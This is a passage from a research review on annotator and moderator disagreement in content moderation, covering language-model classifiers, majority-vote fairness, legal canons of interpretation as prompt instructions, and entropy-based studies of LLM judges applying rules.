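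Other disagreements came from the policy. Some annotators flagged replies in which the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others flagged replies that asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The official label for these replies is "safe", but the policy doesn't specify how to treat them. If the label were decided by majority vote, one reading would be adopted and the drafters might not learn that annotators had read the policy in two ways.

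The same method revealed differences between age groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to consider this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

It is hard to tell whether annotators disagree because their values differ or because the policy is unclear. A new rule that chatbots must correct false claims would settle the label for the flat-Earth conversation, but only by siding with one group. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes overlap, and note that their method shows what annotators disagree about, but not why. Researchers still have to examine the examples and judge the cause.

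### Disputed decisions on Reddit

Annotators usually label posts separately, but moderators can reverse one another's decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied these reversals in five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. The communities had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so they don't represent Reddit as a whole.

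The logs contain 4,272,178 decisions to approve or remove content, covering about 3.7 million comments. Human moderators made 55.9% of the decisions and bots made the rest. Alipour and colleagues excluded everything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in case language models had changed how people moderated.

The researchers counted a comment as disputed if at least two different moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions about it. For example, a bot might remove a comment because of a banned word, a human might restore it, and another human might remove it again. The researchers treated the last decision as the correct label.

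Decisions about disputed comments made up 13.54% of all decisions, which Alipour and colleagues describe as one in seven cases. The share of comments that were disputed must be smaller, because each disputed comment received at least two decisions. The 578,251 decisions about disputed comments can cover at most about 289,000 comments, or roughly 8% of all comments.

In many disputes, a person was correcting crude software. About 46% of decisions on disputed comments came from cases involving a bot. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a human usually then approved it. One bot enforcing a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains the letters "tren".

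Other disputes required judgement. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed comments that had a usable reason, and about 5% of the undisputed ones. Harassment, hate speech and brigading, in which users of one community descend on another to disrupt it, were also more common among disputed comments. These labels often depend on a user's intent, which the text may not reveal. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting rules.

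Reddit's final labels reflect the last moderator's decision rather than a vote. If two moderators remove a comment and a third restores it, the comment stays up. Moderators who reversed another human's decision had been moderators for 51 days longer, on average, than the person they reversed. A model trained on these labels learns the view of whoever acted last, which may not be the majority's.

### How models handled the disputed comments

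Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half approvals and half removals. Each model received the comment and the community's name, description and rules. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove". Random guessing would score about 0.5 at best.

| Type of case | Macro-F1, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.58–0.61 |
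| Undisputed, bot involved | 0.38–0.51 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.39–0.52 |
| Disputed, bot involved | 0.56–0.60 |

When humans disagreed with each other, no model did clearly better than chance. Disputes involving a bot were nearly as easy for the models as undisputed human decisions, probably because a model can often detect a word filter's mistake.

The scores are low even for undisputed cases, perhaps partly because of missing information. Almost 40% of the comments entered the logs because moderators were reviewing a whole thread, so the text of those comments may have had little to do with the decisions. Alipour and colleagues did not test how well people would do with the same limited information.

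In disputed cases, Llama 70B, the best of the six models, agreed with individual human moderators more often when the text gave clear evidence for the final label and when the moderator was more experienced. It also agreed slightly more often with removals than with approvals. For a comment of average difficulty outside the study's topic categories, the estimates imply that the model matched about 53% of removals and 49% of approvals.

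Alipour and colleagues don't establish what causes this difference. One possibility is that a model can find the rule that a removed comment breaks, while a decision to approve may depend on local customs that the rules don't mention.

A simpler explanation is that the model outputs "remove" slightly too often. If one human removes a comment and another approves it, the model's label can match only one of them. A model biased towards "remove" will match more of the removals, even if it captures both kinds of decision equally well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to adjust for how often the model outputs "remove" overall.

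### Whether models follow the majority

Training on majority labels can make a model better at predicting the majority's answer but worse at recognising disagreement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHALA-LLM* on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in different ways and asked it what share of people would choose each answer. The distance in the table is 0 if the predicted shares match the real ones exactly and 1 if they are as different as possible.

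| Training | Majority label correct (%) | Distance from annotators' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.3 | 0.375 |
| Majority labels | 69.9 | 0.477 |
| Full range of answers | 76.8 | 0.181 |

The model trained on the full range of answers did best on both measures, so preserving disagreement did not make it worse at identifying the majority answer. Its training also gave more weight to examples people disagreed on. Majority labels don't always increase the distance. Wu and colleagues found that these labels reduced it from 0.640 to 0.580 on a dataset of emotional speech. Neither dataset concerns content moderation.

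*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason about problems that have a single checkable answer, in tests that included hate speech. For posts on which between a third and half of annotators held the minority view, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. They predicted the majority's label better in only 36% of comparisons.

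The type of training may matter more than the reasoning itself. In Ni and colleagues' tests, asking ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions for posts that divided annotators in 70% of comparisons. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner might have the same weakness, because its training also rewarded a single right answer for each post, but Ni and colleagues didn't test any classifier like it.

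A model's certainty can still partly reflect disagreement among annotators. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on ratings of hate speech, offensiveness, violence and unacceptable comments. The models were less certain about posts that divided the annotators. But they sometimes gave a rating that no annotator had chosen, and the larger models did so more confidently than the smaller ones. A model's label may therefore not represent the majority view, or even the view of any one annotator.

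### Whose majority

*NLPositionality* (Santy et al., 2023) reported that the datasets and models it studied agreed most closely with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Agreement has also varied by group in more recent tests.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test takes three human labels for each post, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes across the dataset. A model passes if the test shows with statistical confidence that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. With each model's best prompt, 95 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed.

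On DICES, four models passed when the human labels came from the whole pool of annotators. Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 groups based on age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx annotators.

This result shows that passing with the whole pool is little evidence of how a model would do with any one group. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group, a model usually passed if it followed the larger group and rarely passed if it followed the smaller one. The result doesn't prove that the three models disagree with Latinx annotators more than those annotators disagree with one another, because a model can also fail when there is too little evidence to be confident.

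Annotators' labels also depend on whether they belong to the group a post is about. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders labeled posts toxic more often than group members did. Existing moderation systems averaged only 63.6% accuracy on the paper's dataset, possibly because developers had relied too heavily on outsiders' labels. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of reclaimed slurs, uses majority votes as its reference, so it could have the same problem if most votes came from outsiders.

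### The arithmetic of majority rule

Suppose ten annotators label ten borderline adverts. Six of them want to allow every advert, and the other four want to remove every one. A classifier that follows the majority allows all ten adverts and scores 100% against the majority labels, even though it disagrees with 40% of the annotators on every advert.

Now suppose each advert still splits the group six to four, but different people are in the minority each time. Each annotator could then agree with the classifier on six of the ten adverts. The vote counts and the majority labels are the same as before, so an operator can tell the two situations apart only by keeping each annotator's individual labels.

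An operator could instead let one randomly chosen annotator decide each advert. In the first situation, the minority's label would apply to four adverts on average. But nearly identical adverts would often get different labels, and advertisers couldn't predict which ones the site would allow.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) show how these rules might affect real groups. They used the opinions of 16,221 Americans on whether 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan should be removed. For the same comments, women had an estimated 33% chance of wanting removal and men 30%. The estimates were 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents.

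The researchers then simulated teams of moderators with different members and measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group each team would remove. When one randomly chosen moderator decided each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were less protected than others until about 40% of the moderators were lesbian, gay or bisexual. When a majority vote of five moderators decided, this threshold rose to about 70%. Black respondents were less protected than white respondents until about 60% of the moderators were Black.

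Hiring moderators in proportion to the population doesn't guarantee equal protection, because small groups whose views differ from the majority's will lose most votes. In the simulation, Black respondents and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents remained the least protected even when moderators matched the US population.

These figures don't describe any actual platform. The respondents gave their own views and had no policy to apply. Chen and Lee also estimated many of the votes in the five-person simulation, because most people had rated only a few comments. A detailed policy would probably reduce the differences, as it did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but it would help least with the cases it leaves unclear.

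Majority rule can also remove too much. *ModelCitizens* suggests that outsiders may flag posts that members of a group consider harmless. Lowering the threshold for removal would help with the problem shown in the simulation, where a majority may leave up comments that a smaller group finds toxic, but it would make over-removal worse.

### Ordinary meaning in law

American judges often give the words of a law or contract their "ordinary meaning", which is how ordinary speakers of English would understand them. A judge's reading is then a claim about most speakers, so a survey can test it. During arguments in *Facebook v. Duguid*, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful approach would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers.

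In a concurring opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom reported asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word was part of a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered a claim about an in-ground trampoline he had installed. ChatGPT gave a broad definition that included changing a yard for practical as well as aesthetic purposes. Newsom later asked about "physically restrained" in a case about someone who had threatened people with a gun.

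Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, summarises Newsom's reasons. Language models are trained on huge amounts of everyday writing and can use context to distinguish "bat" the animal from "bat" the sports equipment. They are also much cheaper and faster than surveys. Judges already have some discretion when they choose among dictionary definitions, and they seldom explain their choice. Newsom recommended that judges who use models publish their questions and the answers.

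Newsom also recognised that models can invent information and that their training data may underrepresent people who write little online. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT's answer included the sled but not the regional meaning, a knitted cap. He saw a further risk that lawyers might rephrase a question until they get the answer they want, and he opposed letting models replace human judgement.

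*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers are stable and whether they match people's answers in a survey. It used 138 invented insurance disputes that researchers had already put to more than 1,300 Americans, with about 30 answers per dispute. For example, a policy might cover car accessories, and the question would be whether ordinary speakers would call a GPS device an accessory.

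The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine ways. They reversed "yes or no", asked whether the person was *not* covered, or offered the same answers as a multiple-choice question. None of these changes affected the facts or the insurance policy, so a reliable model should have reached the same conclusion every time. This happened in only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs.

That result understates the models' reliability, because a single different answer out of nine counts as inconsistent and some versions contained double negatives that people also find confusing. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 disputes. But even after excluding the four most problematic versions, Purushothama and colleagues found full agreement in only 33% of cases.

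GPT-4 also came closest to the survey responses. With the simplest question, its probabilities could predict the majority's answer 83% of the time, but only after the researchers used the survey to choose the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute about paint leaking from a bathtub, GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the claim was covered.

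These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and many were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Newer reasoning models may be more consistent, but a model could give the same answer to every version of a question and still be wrong about how most people use the word. An operator would still need survey results to check the model's answers against.

Another difficulty is that asking for "the" ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out. If 55% of people think pepper spray is a dangerous weapon and 45% disagree, the most accurate answer is that speakers are divided.

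### When a majority should decide

A majority has authority over a rule if the people responsible for the rule have given it that authority. A forum's members might vote on their own policy, or the operator might write "Remove an advert if most of our users would consider the product a dangerous weapon". The majority view would then settle the label, even if the result surprised the drafters.

Without such a provision, the majority view is only evidence, though it can be good evidence of what a policy's words mean, because users have to rely on ordinary meanings to know what they may post. If 95% of users think that "dangerous weapon" excludes pepper spray, removing an advert for it would punish the seller under a reading that almost no users share. This argument is much weaker when the split is 60 to 40, because many users would expect each label.

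Drafters can override ordinary meaning by defining a term. If the weapons policy defined "dangerous weapons" to include pepper spray, a survey showing that most people disagree would be a reason to reconsider the definition, but not to ignore it. Majority opinion is even less relevant to missing facts, because a vote can't establish whether the user who posted a rifle with the caption "message me" wanted to sell it.

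If the weapons policy does not cover body armour and most annotators voted to remove adverts for it, they would be filling the gap with a new rule. Only people with the authority to change the policy should do that.

A majority's opinion is also weak evidence when a rule exists to protect a minority. If a policy bans insults against a religious group, members of that group may recognise insults that outsiders miss. Giving their views more weight would help, but they may also disagree among themselves. An operator would then have to decide again whether the majority should prevail, this time within the group.

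Supporters of majority rule can reply that a platform needs one label for each post, and that if annotators split 60 to 40, following the majority disappoints fewer people. A vote also gives each annotator equal influence and leaves less to the discretion of a single moderator or model. These arguments are good when the losing side changes from post to post, but weaker when the same people are outvoted every time.

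A classifier usually only guesses at the majority view. A model may reason that "most people would consider pepper spray a weapon" without any survey data, and its training data may overrepresent some groups. An operator who wants the majority view to count should specify the group in the policy and survey its members about a sample of borderline posts. The most informative posts would be those where the majority's answer differs from the label the model gives when it has only the category name. If the model still gives that label on these posts when asked what most of the group would say, it is probably relying on its prior.

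## Legal canons as reading instructions

An operator can tell the classifier how to read the policy instead of leaving unclear cases to the model's prior, a guess at the policy's purpose or a vote. Lawyers have long read legal texts using general rules called canons, such as "a specific provision prevails over a general one". The operator can add a canon to the system message without changing the policy.

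### Textualism and purposivism

Judges disagree about how to read statutes, and this affects which canons they trust. Textualists ask what the enacted words would convey to a reasonable reader, while purposivists ask which reading best serves the law's aim. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), both groups generally want to follow the meaning Congress intended but disagree about how to find it.

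Textualism and purposivism overlap. *New Textualism and Normative Canons* (2013) points out that most purposivists follow a law's purpose only as far as its words allow. A purposivist and a textualist could both leave the chef's knife review up by taking "knives" to mean knives made as weapons, the first because of the policy's likely aim and the second because of the neighbouring words "guns" and "explosives". They are more likely to disagree about the lesson on turning a pipe into a bomb. It is educational in the ordinary sense, so a strict textualist might allow it and leave the drafters to correct their policy, while a purposivist would look for a narrower sense of "educational".

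Neither theory settles the label for pepper spray, because the weapons policy states no purpose and "dangerous weapon" is vague in its ordinary meaning. More specific canons might settle it.

### Six canons applied to the weapons policy

The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) divides canons into semantic canons, which are presumptions about how people use language, and substantive canons, which favour certain outcomes.

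One semantic canon, *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), limits general words to things like the listed examples. Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, gives the Roman example of a will that left someone certain wines and "all sweet things". The jurist Labeo thought the sweet things included only drinks. Strictly, the canon applies only when general words follow a list, and the weapons policy puts them first. A related canon, *noscitur a sociis*, lets readers interpret any word from the words around it, whatever their order.

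Guns, knives and explosives can all easily kill, and pepper spray rarely does, so on this reading the pepper spray advert doesn't violate the policy. But a reader could also describe the three examples as things people use to hurt each other, which would include pepper spray. The canon doesn't specify how broadly to define the category the examples share.

Under another canon, *expressio unius*, naming one thing excludes others. The weapons policy names weapons and not armour, so the body armour advert doesn't violate it. Judicature's *A Dozen Canons of Statutory and Constitutional Text Construction* includes a related canon, under which a matter the text doesn't cover counts as not covered. Adding this closure rule to the prompt would fill the gap. *Expressio unius* also supports removing the chef's knife review, because the policy exempts educational content and doesn't mention product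 reviews. It offers little guidance on pepper spray, because "such as" marks the listed weapons as examples rather than a complete list.

The canon that the specific prevails over the general seems to apply to the gun shop's safety lesson with a discount code, but it can support either outcome. If the educational allowance is a specific exception to a general ban on promotion, the post stays up. The ban could also count as the more specific provision, because it addresses weapons while "educational content" could concern any subject. In that case the ban prevails and the post violates the policy.

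Judges also read a text as a whole, so that each part has some effect. If "promote" meant only "advertise", the educational allowance would rarely apply, because few adverts are educational. If "promote" includes praise, the allowance also protects a history lesson that admires a rifle's design. The broader reading makes the praise for the grandfather's hunting rifle a violation. But the inference is weak, because drafters often add unnecessary sentences. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US Supreme Court has accepted that "redundancies are common in statutory drafting".

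Courts may also depart from the literal meaning of a text to avoid an absurd result. Allowing a lesson in bomb-making would probably count as absurd, but removing the chef's knife review might not, because a site could have a sensible reason to ban all knives, such as its courier refusing to carry them.

Under the rule of lenity, a substantive canon, judges resolve doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so that people have fair warning of what the law forbids. Applied to content moderation, lenity would favour the user and allow the pepper spray advert, the praise for the rifle and the gun shop's lesson. Judges use it only as a tie-breaker, when other tools leave a statute ambiguous. That makes it useful for a classifier that must return a label, provided the operator would rather miss a violation than remove a permitted post.

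None of these canons helps with the photo of a rifle captioned "message me", where the problem is a missing fact.

### Llewellyn's opposed pairs

Canons can also contradict each other. Suppose the drafters had banned promoting "guns, knives and explosives designed to injure people". Under the series-qualifier canon, "designed to injure people" modifies every item in the list, so the ban doesn't cover a chef's knife. Under the last-antecedent canon, it modifies only "explosives", so the ban covers all knives.

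The US Supreme Court has used both canons. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), a statute set a minimum sentence for people previously convicted of "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". The Court applied "involving a minor or ward" only to the last item, so a conviction for abusing an adult also counted. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Court applied a closing phrase to both verbs before it.

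Chen quotes two examples from Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Lockhart*. Someone who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie" doesn't mean an actor from some other film. But someone who hopes to meet "a President, Supreme Court Justice, or actor involved with Star Wars" would presumably be happy to meet any President. The two phrases have the same grammar, but we read them differently because we know what people tend to want.

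The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought such conflicts were normal. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (1950), he wrote that "there are two opposing canons on almost every point" and listed 28 pairs. The table applies four of them to the weapons policy.

| Post | Canon for "violates" | Canon for "does not violate" |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray advert | General terms have a general meaning | Specific terms nearby can limit general ones |
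| Chef's knife review | Plain language must take effect | Plain language gives way if the result would be absurd |
| Gun shop's lesson | Read an exception strictly | Extend an exception to cases that share its reason |
| Body armour advert | A law can reach beyond its text to serve its purpose | A law cannot go beyond its text |

Llewellyn thought that judges usually choose the reading that makes good sense of the situation, within limits set by the words and by judicial tradition. A lawyer who relies on a canon must therefore persuade the court by other means. In an example close to pepper spray, he thought that a "dangerous weapon" statute from 1840 could cover tear gas, because courts have to apply old words to things their drafters never contemplated.

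If Llewellyn is right, a long list of canons might not constrain a classifier at all, because the model could choose a label for the pepper spray advert using its prior and then cite whichever canon supports that label.

In *Dueling Canons*, Krishnakumar (2016) found some support for this worry in Supreme Court cases where the majority and the dissent used the same interpretive tools to reach opposite results. Canons did not seem to make justices vote against their ideology. But the Supreme Court hears unusually difficult cases, so its disagreements may exaggerate how often canons conflict in practice.

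### Replies to Llewellyn

Many of the pairs may only appear to conflict. *Only a Sith Thinks Like That* (Sinclair, 2006) examines the first seven and argues that each canon has conditions for its proper use. For example, the Supreme Court held in *Gooch v. United States* that *ejusdem generis* helps when the meaning of general words is uncertain but can't defeat a law's obvious purpose. Sinclair regards a canon as a summary of a common line of reasoning and thinks it is a mistake to apply one where that reasoning doesn't hold. An operator who pastes a canon into a prompt without its conditions makes this mistake more likely.

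Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, tested how often opposed canons leave readers divided, using 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow a text's plain meaning by choosing one canon over another. When 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people read the disputed words, about three-quarters tended to agree on one interpretation, and the court had chosen that interpretation in about four out of five cases. So an opposing canon is often available but persuades few readers. The sample may favour clear cases, however, because a judge is less likely to claim a plain meaning when the text is very unclear.

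Chen accepts that canons conflict but compares them to proverbs, which can contradict one another and still improve people's decisions. On this view, a canon is useful if it makes readers consider an interpretation they would have missed. Chen tested four canons on more than 1,500 English speakers. *Ejusdem generis* and *expressio unius* changed how people read ambiguous text, but *noscitur a sociis* and the last-antecedent canon had no apparent effect.

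*Recasting Canons of Interpretation and Construction into "Canonical" Queries* (Lloyd, 2022) proposes turning canons into neutral questions that readers can use as a checklist. An operator could ask a classifier whether the listed weapons share a feature that pepper spray lacks, instead of telling it to limit general words. The classifier might then consider both readings, but it would still have to choose between them.

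Users may also read rules differently from the way canons prescribe. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) gave 4,500 Americans scenarios in which various canons would apply. Participants followed many of the canons, and the researchers describe the participants' approach as an "intuitive anti-literalism". An operator who tells a classifier to read every rule literally may therefore get labels that surprise users.

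*Justice Scalia's Unfinished Business in Statutory Interpretation* counts more than a hundred presumptions that textualists favour, with no defined method of choosing among them. Unlike a court, an operator can choose two and rank them, for example: "Limit general words to things like the listed examples. If you are still in doubt, allow the post." Under these instructions, the model should allow the pepper spray advert, because it is unclear how broadly to describe the examples. But if the model's prior strongly favours classifying pepper spray as a dangerous weapon, it will not treat the case as doubtful and so will not apply the second instruction.

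### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

One way to test canons is to give the same cases to several models, with and without a canon, and measure how much the models disagree. Entropy is a common measure of disagreement. If *p* is the share of readers who answer "violates" and the rest answer "does not violate", the entropy in bits is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when all readers agree and 1 bit when they split evenly. If four of five models output "violates", *p* is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. A three-to-two split gives 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97 bits. With five models and two labels, a single case can only have an entropy of 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits.

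Entropy measures consistency but not correctness, because the formula gives the same result whichever label is in the majority. If four of five models agree on the pepper spray advert, the entropy is 0.72 bits whether those four would remove it or allow it.

### Disagreement without guidance

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used entropy to test reading instructions on language models. This is not the team that studied codebooks for political events. The paper adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, a list of principles for training its model Claude. Each rule governs an AI assistant's reply, and one requires the reply to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment".

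Five open models judged 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and ChatGPT. The models were Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B. Each received one rule, the user's prompt and the assistant's reply, and had to say whether the reply complied by giving a yes or no and a confidence score, without explanation.

To save computing power, the researchers first tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations, without giving the judges guidance on how to read the rules. For 20 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed in 94% of conversations on a rule that replies must recognise a right to equality and protection from discrimination, and in 86% on a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

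The average entropy for the equality rule was 0.81 bits. A divided panel can produce only two entropy values, so we can estimate that the judges split four to one on about 41% of conversations and three to two on about 53%.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from rules that have little to do with the conversation. If a user asks for a soup recipe and the assistant provides one, the reply neither recognises nor denies a right to equality. A judge could answer "no" because the rule requires recognition, or "yes" because the rule seems irrelevant. He et al. note that the training method behind these rules doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies. A content policy that mainly prohibits things would cause less of this disagreement, because an irrelevant post doesn't break a prohibition.

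### Which way the models lean

The study then tested twelve reading strategies, each a short instruction based on a legal principle. Narrow, which resembles textualism, requires the judge to apply the words as written without guessing at their purpose. Broad, which resembles purposivism, requires the reading that best achieves the rule's purpose. The other ten come from canons collected by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. They include *expressio unius*, the whole-text canon and the rule that specific provisions prevail over general ones, but not *ejusdem generis*, the rule of lenity or the absurdity doctrine.

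To find each judge's default, the researchers looked at conversations where Narrow and Broad led the same judge to opposite answers, and checked which answer matched the one it gave without guidance. Averaged over the 56 rules, all five judges leaned towards Broad. The tendency varied in strength by judge and rule, and most judges leaned towards Narrow on a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions.

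A broad reading is not necessarily stricter, since someone who reads the weapons policy by its purpose may remove the pepper spray advert but keep the chef's knife review. So the result doesn't show that unguided models flag too much. It also may not hold for other models, since Claude 3 Opus mostly followed the literal wording in the experiments on rules and their purposes.

### What the reading strategies changed

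The main experiment used the five rules with the highest entropy and all 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy in bits without guidance and with seven of the twelve strategies. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.02 or ±0.03 bits.

| Strategy | Equality | Few assumptions about the user | Caution | Humanity's benefit | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
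| Narrow | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Broad | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Naming one thing excludes others | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Specific prevails over general | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Read the text as a whole | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Every word adds meaning | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| A repeated word keeps its meaning | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

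Entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of twelve strategies and five rules. Two combinations showed no change to two decimal places, and three showed a slight rise. The most effective strategy differed from rule to rule. *Expressio unius* reduced disagreement most on the equality rule but made no difference on the rule about caution.

Some of the improvement may not come from the canons. The rule about humanity's benefit is a single sentence with no repeated terms, so the canon about repeated words has nothing to apply to. Yet that canon lowered entropy from 0.76 to 0.67, about as much as Broad did. The prompts with a strategy also had an introduction telling judges that many rules contain ambiguities they must resolve. The prompt without a strategy lacked this introduction, which may have had its own effect. A control prompt with the introduction and an irrelevant instruction would have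 separated that effect from the effect of the canons.

A strategy can also create disagreement among judges who had agreed. To account for this, He et al. took the average fall in entropy on conversations that had divided the judges and subtracted the average rise on conversations where they had agreed. All twelve strategies lowered the overall average entropy for the rule about humanity's benefit, but only "every word adds meaning" helped by this measure.

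The two results are compatible because the rule had divided the judges in most conversations. Suppose entropy falls by 0.15 bits in each of 86 divided conversations and rises by 0.40 in each of the 14 undivided ones. The overall average falls by about 0.07 bits, but the net measure is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25. Some rise is expected in the undivided conversations, since entropy that starts at 0 cannot fall. Even so, an operator who applies a canon to every post may make labels less consistent where they already agreed.

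Opposite instructions can both increase agreement among judges. On the rule about assumptions, the Narrow instruction lowered entropy from 0.59 to 0.47, and the Broad instruction lowered it to 0.40. An operator could not tell from increased agreement alone which instruction produced better labels.

### Whether fewer strategies mean less disagreement

He and colleagues explain the improvement with a general argument. They assume that each model implicitly picks a reading strategy for each case, and infer that restricting the available strategies cannot increase entropy because there are fewer to choose from.

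Permitting fewer strategies can increase disagreement. Suppose a reader applies each of the twelve strategies once to the pepper spray advert, and eleven lead to "violates" and one to "does not violate". The entropy of the labels is 0.41 bits. If the operator then permits only two strategies, one that leads to each label, the entropy rises to 1 bit. A restriction guarantees agreement only if the remaining strategies all give the same label.

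The study's appendix shows the same thing. The researchers started with the two strategies that disagreed most, then added the others one at a time, always choosing whichever one left entropy highest. After the first few, additions often lowered entropy, so removing those later strategies would have raised it. The researchers also acknowledge that constraints don't always reduce disagreement in practice, which they attribute partly to models' limited ability to follow the strategies.

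It is also doubtful that models differ because they pick different strategies. The equality rule divided the five judges more than any other rule. But when Qwen2.5-32B applied the twelve strategies to each of the 56 rules, the equality rule produced the least disagreement, at most 0.029 bits on average. Changing the strategy hardly affected Qwen's answers, so the division between the judges must come largely from something else, possibly different priors or different ways of handling irrelevant rules.

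### Rewriting rules to reduce disagreement

The second experiment kept the same strategies but changed the rules. A single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each rule under all twelve strategies, so entropy here measures disagreement between one model's readings. The researchers chose the five rules with the highest entropy and had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite them.

The researchers tried two methods. In the first, they prompted the smaller model with the rule and three conversations that had caused disagreement. The model wrote ten revisions per round, and they kept the one with the lowest entropy. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement fell below 0.01 bits.

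The other method used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The reward was 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original text. The similarity term discouraged large edits, but it compared characters rather than meanings, so adding the word "not" would barely lower the similarity score.

The table summarises the best revisions that most human annotators thought had kept the original meaning. Entropy is the average over the 5,000 test conversations, which the rewriting model had not seen in training.

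| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
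| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first revision turns a duty to oppose torture into a ban on promoting it. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader could find that it breaks the original rule, but it plainly satisfies the new one. Much of the new agreement may therefore come from the rule requiring less. He et al. acknowledge that revisions can shift a rule's meaning and give the torture rule as an example. Seven annotators rated how well the revisions kept the original meaning, from −1 (significantly changed) to 1 (mostly preserved), and this revision averaged 0.43.

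The prompting method often changed the meaning much more. Most annotators accepted its revision for only one of the five rules. It replaced the rule about long-term risks with a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers could probably agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the new requirement has almost nothing to do with the original rule.

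The same could happen to the weapons policy. A model rewriting it to maximise agreement might delete the words "dangerous weapons, such as", which would remove the doubt about pepper spray but open the loophole for crossbows. The study's human check compares the wording of two rules, but drafters would also need to see which labels change.

### From assistants' replies to users' posts

Neither experiment used a content policy or users' posts. Each judge read one rule at a time, usually a single sentence, whereas a content policy has several provisions that can conflict. Canons about exceptions and about the text as a whole would apply more often to a content policy, so they might help more, but they might also fail more often. When Zhang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on long policies, it usually failed to combine a rule with its exception. A model that doesn't find the exception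 can't apply the canon that a specific provision prevails over a general one.

The judges are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they gave answers without explanations. A reasoning classifier might follow a canon more closely, because it could work through the canon step by step before choosing a label.

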